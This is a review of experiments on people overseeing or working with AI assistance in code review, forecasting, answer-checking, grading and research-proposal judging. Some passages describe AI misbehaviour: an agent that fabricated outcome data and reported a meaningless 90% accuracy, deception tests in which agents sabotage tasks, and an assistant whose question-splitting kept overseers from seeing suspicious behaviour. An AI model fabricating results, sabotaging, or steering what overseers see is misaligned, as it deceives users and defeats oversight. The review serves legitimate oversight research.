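Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment on AI-assisted code review with 29 developers. The researchers inserted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, into 12 small programs. The developers wrote 72 reviews, a third without AI and a third starting from a GPT-4 review. The rest started from a review that listed every inserted problem and that the developers believed an AI had written.

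| Average per review, unless stated | No AI | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers with GPT-4's review reported about four more issues than those without it, but found no more of the inserted problems. Two outside developers rated the extra issues from GPT-4 as less serious, on average, than the inserted problems. AI help didn't save time or make the developers more confident. Even the complete review saved no significant time, because developers still had to check each comment.

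GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the inserted problems on average. If these were a random sample, and developers had found the rest at the same rate as when they worked alone, they would have ended up with about 71% of the problems in total. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers focused on the places GPT-4 had marked and barely looked for other problems.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. GPT-4 may have found mostly the easy problems, which the developers would have found anyway. If so, we would expect 50% even from people who read everything carefully. The count of different lines has a similar weakness, because two developers who keep the same AI comments will mark the same lines. The result on inserted problems is also imprecise. The odds of finding one were almost identical with and without GPT-4, but the standard error implies a 95% interval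 for the odds ratio from about half to double.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This would keep the AI from influencing their initial search for problems, but the researchers didn't test it and it wouldn't save time.

Evidence from workplaces is less controlled. Yang and colleagues describe an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

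### Which reviewers gain?

The code review experiments provide little evidence on why AI assistance helps some expert reviewers and harms others. Tufano and colleagues adjusted for years of programming experience, which didn't significantly predict how many of the inserted problems a developer found. They didn't report whether experience altered the effect of the AI. None of the developers knew the programs beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity with the code alters that effect.

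*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two AI tools with developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One presented a review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. The developers generally preferred to have the review first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. However, people may prefer a tool that doesn't help them find bugs.

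Other recent experiments vary the code's author instead of the reviewer's assistant. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people reviewing code, some of it labeled as AI-written. As the title indicates, the label was associated with more time but not closer scrutiny. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) is a controlled experiment on how people regard AI-written security fixes. Neither tests what happens when an AI comments on the code.

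The best evidence on expertise comes from a related task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up that information from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the accuracy of about 90% it reported was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this kind of error.

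Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often delegated and then struggled to judge the output. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Nobody did this task without AI, so the study can't show whether the agent helped experts more than novices. It does suggest that novices may not notice when AI work that looks finished is invalid.

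### Slower but feeling faster

If an organisation can't sort reviewers by experience, it might ask them whether the AI helps. A trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems, suggests that their answers could be badly wrong. The trial studied writing code, not reviewing it, but it compared the benefit people felt with what the researchers measured.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

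| Estimated by | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| Developers, in advance | −24% |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On these figures, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, and the developer would believe afterward that it had taken 80. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers believed they had made.

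The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI felt like less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed. Reviewers who use AI don't see which bugs they would have caught alone, either. Similarly, some readers in the follow-up to the British breast-screening trial found the prompts more useful when the software was mostly failing.

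The slowdown seemed larger on tasks the developers already knew well. One developer said that an agent couldn't do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. This fits the idea that experts have less to gain, but the data on familiarity cover only the later tasks. Becker and colleagues also warn against relying on any one of these subgroup results.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the other 47, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

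The true gains are probably larger than the trial measured. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for that reason. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain, or at least those expected to gain most.

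Developers may overestimate AI's average benefit and still be partly right about which tasks to use it for. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit.

Reported benefits have grown much faster than these measurements. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

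METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that gives everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants tried to make the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. The pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI, but it makes it even less likely that the 2025 slowdown still holds.

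### What changes with stronger critics

AI critics have improved much since GPT-4. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The original reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

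Much of that improvement came from Opus 5 making more comments, about six per review compared with about two for Opus 4.6. If we count only the first comment, the share of bugs caught rose from 36% to 42%. Every pull request contained a known bug, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the other comments were false. Opus 5 may therefore also give reviewers more false leads to check.

Yang and colleagues calculate that humans and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure combines what each found separately, so it assumes that reviewers with AI comments would still find everything they found alone. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that. If reviewers accepted every correct comment but looked for nothing else, they would catch 71.9%, about 10 points below the combined figure but well above the original reviewers' 50%. So with a critic this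 good, an average reviewer would still do better than alone, even with narrower attention. A reviewer who could catch 80% alone would do about 8 points worse.

The 50% comes from how Yang and colleagues built the test and doesn't measure how good reviewers are. The critics' performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines (23% against 46%), so finding them more often required knowledge of the wider project. Reviewers who have that knowledge lose the most by checking only the code the AI flags.

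The bugs that reach a human reviewer may also be getting harder to find. If an AI writes the code, tests it and passes it through an AI critic, most of the easy mistakes will be gone. Those left will include some the critic can't detect, as in OpenAI's competition problems, where critiques didn't help people choose. Reviewers would then seldom find anything, and the absence of AI comments would be least reliable as a sign of correct code when they most needed a warning.

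No one has yet measured how much any particular reviewer gains or loses, and the METR trial suggests that asking reviewers won't give a reliable answer. An organisation could get a better one by hiding known bugs in test code, similar to those OpenAI's contractors inserted. It could then randomly show or withhold the critic's comments and count what each reviewer catches and what they wrongly reject.

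## Forecasters with AI assistants

A forecaster gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. Neither the forecaster nor the AI can look up the answer, but events eventually show who was right. Code review usually lacks such a check, and the chest X-rays needed a panel of experts to decide the answer. Calibration, which may help predict which radiologists gain from AI, is easy to measure in forecasting because forecasters state their confidence every time. Researchers can also measure forecasters' skill in advance on other questions.

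The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over many questions, the score rewards honesty. On events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.25.

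### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people from an online research platform a chat assistant and asked them six forecasting questions about the end of 2023, then five weeks or so away. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to act as a "superforecaster" (a person with an exceptional forecasting record), start from base rates (how often similar things have happened) and give a range of uncertainty. A second group had the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

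The forecasters estimated quantities rather than probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use the Brier score. Instead, they measured how far each answer was from the truth, limited the influence of extreme answers, and divided by the spread of the control group's errors to make the questions comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not significant.

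The researchers also asked both assistants for direct forecasts. The first two columns of numbers below show the errors in those forecasts, and the other three show the participants' average errors.

| Question | Good assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | Control group | With good assistant | With biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
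| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing power | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question strongly affected the averages. Many participants may have confused the network's computing power, a number in the hundreds of millions, with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast with the biased assistant was five orders of magnitude higher than with the good one, and happened to be much closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024). But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

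### Why would bad advice help?

The biased assistant's forecasts were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions, but its users did better than the good assistant's users on three of them, including two unrelated to Bitcoin. If people gained from the assistants because the advice was accurate, the biased assistant should have helped much less.

One possible reason is that a bad number can still help someone who doesn't know the rough size of the answer. A forecast of the number of commercial flights that is 46% too high is useful to a person who can't tell whether to guess thousands or millions. If this is right, the biased assistant would give little help to an expert who already knows the scale, and might make their forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that the benefit came partly from discussing the questions with a capable model that was willing to talk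 about numbers.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the control group used a weaker model and also received no forecasts. The researchers acknowledge that, because nobody worked without a chatbot, their data can't rule out harm compared with working alone, but they think it unlikely.

Another experiment found that the most accurate advice isn't always the most useful. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practiced with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, while others saw corrected probabilities or a plain yes or no. When everyone later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the original probabilities had become better calibrated. The part of their Brier score that reflects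 poor calibration had fallen by about a third. This doesn't explain the forecasting result, since the forecasting assistant was overconfident.

### Did weaker forecasters gain more?

Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that either assistant helped weaker forecasters more or less than stronger ones. The estimated difference in benefit was almost zero for both assistants (p = 0.95 and 0.99).

But this was a weak test. The researchers measured skill with three short questions, such as whether the US petrol price would exceed $4 a gallon, and each person's guess at how others would answer. They then split participants into a higher and a lower half. In the control group, the higher half's error on the main questions was only 0.06 lower than the lower half's, which could easily be chance, so the measure barely identified who was good at the task. The estimated difference between the two halves'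 gains is also imprecise. Its standard error implies that one half could have gained about 0.12 more than the other, against an average gain of 0.21 with the good assistant. The participants were also members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about expert forecasters.

### When each forecaster improves and the crowd gets worse

Organisations often average many people's forecasts, because individual errors tend to cancel out. When everyone consults the same AI, their errors can stop cancelling out. Suppose a share price will end the month at $100, and four forecasters predict $80, $90, $110 and $120. Each is wrong by at least $10, but their average is exactly right. Then all four see an AI's forecast of $108 and change their answers to $107, $108, $108 and $109. Each forecast is now closer to the truth, but their average is wrong by $8.

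A simple identity explains the arithmetic:

crowd's squared error = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. Subtracting it from the average individual squared error gives the crowd's squared error: 250 − 250 = 0 before the AI and 64.5 − 0.5 = 64 afterwards. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes group decisions as a race between individual accuracy and diversity, in which the group becomes more accurate only if diversity falls more slowly than individual error.

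Schoenegger and colleagues tested how accurate each group's median was, but not how similar the forecasts were. The error on this measure was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. So the biased assistant seems to have reduced the average person's error by 29% while nearly doubling the group's, much as in the example. However, the paper describes the measure both as the error of the median forecast and as the median of the errors. If the second description is right, the typical user of the biased assistant did worse, and the average improved only because fewer forecasts were far off.

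Consulting different AI systems may not restore much diversity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro also tested whether the site's human forecasters moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared. He found no clear effect after allowing for everyone moving towards the truth, but the analysis had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

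### A small average with large differences behind it

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot with 78 students and other adults in Berkeley. They worked in teams of three, with or without an AI model, but each person entered their own forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events and the price serves as a probability. Ming afterward sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

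| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Went back and forth with the AI, questioning and adding to its reasoning | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone (average) | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The people with AI averaged about 13.6, weighted by group size, which is only slightly better than the 14.7 of those without it. The gain was small because most of them did much better than the people without AI, but nine did much worse and would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

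People with higher scores on tests of reasoning forecast better without AI. When people used AI, reasoning scores no longer predicted accuracy, but scores on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's perspectives did. This finding would matter for choosing overseers if it held up, but there are good reasons to doubt it. People chose their own way of using the AI, two of the groups had nine members, and teammates influenced one another. The scores without AI also varied remarkably little, given that each team drew its own ten questions. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests an error in the data. The abstract's claim that the best group matched or even beat the market is also generous, since the group's 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

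None of these participants were proven forecasters. Spiro calls for a randomised trial of AI assistance. Running one with top forecasters would be the most direct way to find out whether it helps them.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters over the past year. Metaculus runs regular tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom it picks for their records, and a team of the ten best AI bots. It compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

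score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −1.25 in early 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.94), but individual Pros still took the top four places when everyone competed separately. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

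A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. It has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its first two objections are sound. They don't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the Pros answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same period and could discuss them.

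### Is a human adjustment worth making?

As an AI improves, combining its forecasts with a person's helps less. Suppose an AI's predictions of some quantity typically miss by 10 points and a forecaster's by 15. Their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and neither is consistently too high or too low. The AI's average squared error is 100. If the forecaster always chooses the midpoint between the two predictions, the average squared error of the result is 126. The best fixed rule would move only 7% of the way from the AI's prediction to the forecaster's, and its average squared error would be less than 1% below the AI's.

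With the same correlation, a stronger forecaster who also misses by 10 points can lower the average squared error from 100 to 80 by settling halfway between their own number and the AI's. So the weaker forecaster gains more from seeing the AI's number, but only the stronger one has much to contribute. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for yes/no decisions. In its method, a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. This is most likely to beat both the AI and a human majority when people and AI are about equally accurate and their answers aren't too correlated.

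By this reasoning, the near-tie on Metaculus supports combining the Pros' forecasts with the AI's, but gives little reason to let an average person adjust the AI's forecasts. Results from combining human and AI forecasts are mixed. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), markets that mixed people and AI had the lowest error in predicting which sociology and political science findings would replicate, but markets with only people did best in psychology.

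A strong forecaster may gain more from a less accurate assistant if its errors tend to run opposite to the forecaster's own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) combined human forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments with forecasts by GPT-5. A statistical combination had 2.7% less squared error than the best use of the human forecasts alone. When told to reason as a contrarian, GPT-5 became less accurate, but its errors tended to run opposite to the humans', and the improvement grew to 6.5%. Changing the instructions turned a positive correlation between human and AI errors negative in only this one of 12 attempts, so the method isn't yet dependable.

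A person who knows which forecasts to change, for example after hearing news that the AI has missed, could also add more than these averages suggest. That advantage may not last. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where they say the period in which a human partner could make a key difference ran from 1994 to 2004. On Metaculus, the bots went from 20 points behind the Pros to nearly level in about a year.

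## People checking AI answers with AI help

An overseer often has to accept or reject an AI system's answer long before anyone can check it. To study this, researchers use questions whose answers they know and the overseer doesn't. A model answers each question, sometimes wrongly, and a person decides what to believe. The person gets help from the same model or another one, such as a chance to ask questions, a list of things to check, or an argument for the opposite answer.

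People checking AI answers with AI help need to score higher than they would by accepting every answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, help that raises a person's accuracy from 50% to 74% still leaves the result slightly worse than having no overseer.

### An early success

In an early version of this experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

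In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and offered a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

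That rule can produce high scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55% alone. The model is right on 70% of the questions the person knows and 70% of those they don't. If the person keeps the answers they know and uses the model's for the rest, they would score 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, or 82%. That beats both the person and the model alone, but the person hasn't found a flaw in any of the model's reasoning. If the next model correctly answers every question the person knows, the same rule gives the same score as the model alone.

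The transcripts don't prove that people followed this rule. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if questioning the model helped. On a second task, with questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy. The rule would have been of little use there, since participants had no prior knowledge of the stories.

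### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions whose answers people were unlikely to know. Each question had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban (an invented language).

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online could chat with a language model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had copied its answers. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options, and they were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper adds that these arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

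In the main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. The participants, 106 freelancers in Britain, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first gave a probability for each option and then read GPT-4's answer. The instructions described these answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. For each answer, half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check it.

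The list didn't help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse, but there was no such difference in the second wave.

Recchia and colleagues also found that participants with the list moved less far towards GPT-4's answer than the others did when GPT-4 was right, and just as far when it was wrong. The list seems to have lowered a, the chance of accepting a correction, without lowering h, the chance of giving up a right answer.

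The quality of the lists may explain this. Experts reviewed the lists of six suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On average, they thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every list contained at least one useful suggestion, so GPT-4 could help expose its own mistakes, but participants had no good way to tell which suggestions were useful. Even among those GPT-4 marked as high priority, only 55% were.

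Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The breast-screening readers may have reasoned similarly when they saw no prompt for a cancer and felt reassured.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it could be reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in GPT-4's answer and finds no contradiction should become about 80% confident. That person would reasonably become more confident in most of the wrong answers. No group in the experiment did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so we can't tell how much of the rise was bias. Participants moved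 less towards wrong answers than right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

These results come from laypeople, an old model and simple kinds of help. Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about more elaborate methods, such as having two models debate in front of a judge. But they do show that an overseer can spend 20 minutes on each answer without improving on the model's accuracy.

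### Sending the doubtful answers to people

Even if people can't improve on the AI overall, they might improve on it where it is unsure. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving 1,886 questions from nine existing tests to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. Three of the tests involved spotting deception, such as an AI agent sabotaging its own task. The table shows accuracy on some of the tests, using the majority answer where several people answered the same question.

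| Test | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that need a web search (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Deception (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Eight tests together | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People came out ahead only on Hidden Agenda, and there by a single question out of 60. (The total leaves out a ninth test, on which the AI scored 98.3% and had almost nothing to gain.)

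The simplest routing rule used the AI's answer when the AI's confidence reached a threshold and a person's answer otherwise. Other rules also used the person's confidence. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. That is about four more right answers out of 952, and the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small.

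With perfect routing, accuracy would have reached 77.8%, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The best rule captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

People and the AI seemed to notice different things on two of the tests. On Hidden Agenda, people were good at spotting social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. On SHADE-Arena, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A better routing signal could make use of these differences, but nobody has yet shown one that does.

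Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. With 122 test questions, that lead over the AI is less than one question.

People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain wasn't statistically significant. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that people relied too much on the AI. But if people had given up many right answers to follow the AI, their accuracy should have fallen where its main answer was wrong. The AI's second suggestion may have protected them from its wrong answers, although people tended to favour the main answer even when the second suggestion was correct.

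On these low-confidence questions, choosing between the person's answer and the AI's by confidence did beat either answer alone, whether or not people had the extra help. The improvement was statistically significant when Xu and colleagues analysed individual people's answers but not when they used majority answers. So human judgment may help where the AI is unsure, even though the effect almost disappears across all the questions.

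The other kind of help split each question into about nine smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and GPT-5-mini combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on web searches, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions.

The method also failed on deception. When people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini split the question into smaller ones about gardening. None of these was about the AI's behaviour, so people never judged it. An assistant that decides what overseers look at can therefore keep them from seeing a problem, even if none of its advice is wrong.

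### Teachers and deliberately wrong marks

The people in those experiments mostly lacked the knowledge to catch the AI's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave experts a mistake that was easy to find. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise, a checklist showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark at random to a colleague or an algorithm. The fair mark was 8 for teachers whose student had four right answers and 2 for those whose student had one.

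The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far these were from the fair mark, on average.

| Proposed mark | From a colleague | From an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 marks, or 22% of the gap that remained when the marks were attributed to a colleague. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 marks, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no significant difference.

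The AI label matters less here than the teachers' general reluctance to correct marks. Someone who accepted the proposed 5 would be 3 marks away from the fair mark. Teachers had the checklist in front of them, but even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, they were still 1.38 marks away on average. Some may have had their own views about what the work deserved, but experts seem to move towards a proposed mark whoever proposes it.

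The effect of the label on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. A school that chose its most tech-confident staff to check an AI marker might therefore choose people less willing to overrule it. But some of the differences between groups could be due to chance, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution.

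Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer more to a harsh algorithm because harshness makes it seem competent, while they treat a lenient algorithm with more suspicion. The researchers asked teachers what they thought of whoever had proposed the mark, and estimate that beliefs about ability account for 73% of the effect and beliefs about responsibility for 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because each belief was tested separately.)

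This explanation is doubtful. Teachers answered these questions after choosing their mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. They also rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is evidence against the idea that they deferred because they thought the algorithm more able.

The checklist removes most of the difficulty of real oversight, so the experiment measures willingness to overrule an error more than ability to find one. Everyone who marked the work saw a proposed mark, and no one had an AI assistant to help check the work. The result is still useful, because an assistant that finds every error won't help an overseer who doesn't correct them.

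### When the adviser is worse than the expert

In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, the AI was generally more accurate than the people. People can be more accurate than the AI in areas where even experts find it hard to say what a good answer is, such as choosing which AI safety research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer.

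Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Nearly all the other models, including the otherwise stronger Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that chance could produce. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

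The 77% figure is also uncertain. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The test contains only clear cases. Before discussion, and counting every level of confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time.

On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. More reading time might change both scores.

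No researcher in TASTE saw a model's advice, so these figures are extrapolated. They assume that the labels are correct and that the model's errors are independent of the person's. For an expert who is right 77% of the time, the model would be right and the expert wrong on 13.8% of pairs (q1), while the expert would be right and the model wrong on 30.8% (q2). If the expert switched to the model's answer in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, the expert's accuracy would fall by 5.1 percentage points. To break even, the expert would have to accept correct advice at least 2.2 times as readily as wrong advice. A beginner who does no better than guessing would gain 3 points by switching at the same 30% rate.

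An expert could do better by learning where the model goes wrong. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how closely each proposal followed the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on them by 17 points. An expert who knew this could ignore the model on such pairs and still use it on the rest.

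### How overseeing AI differs from reading scans

The medical experiments are an imperfect guide to oversight because an AI adviser may be the same model as the system it checks, or may have learned from much the same data. It could therefore miss the mistakes that the overseer needs to find. Mammogram software has no such connection to the tumours it is meant to detect.

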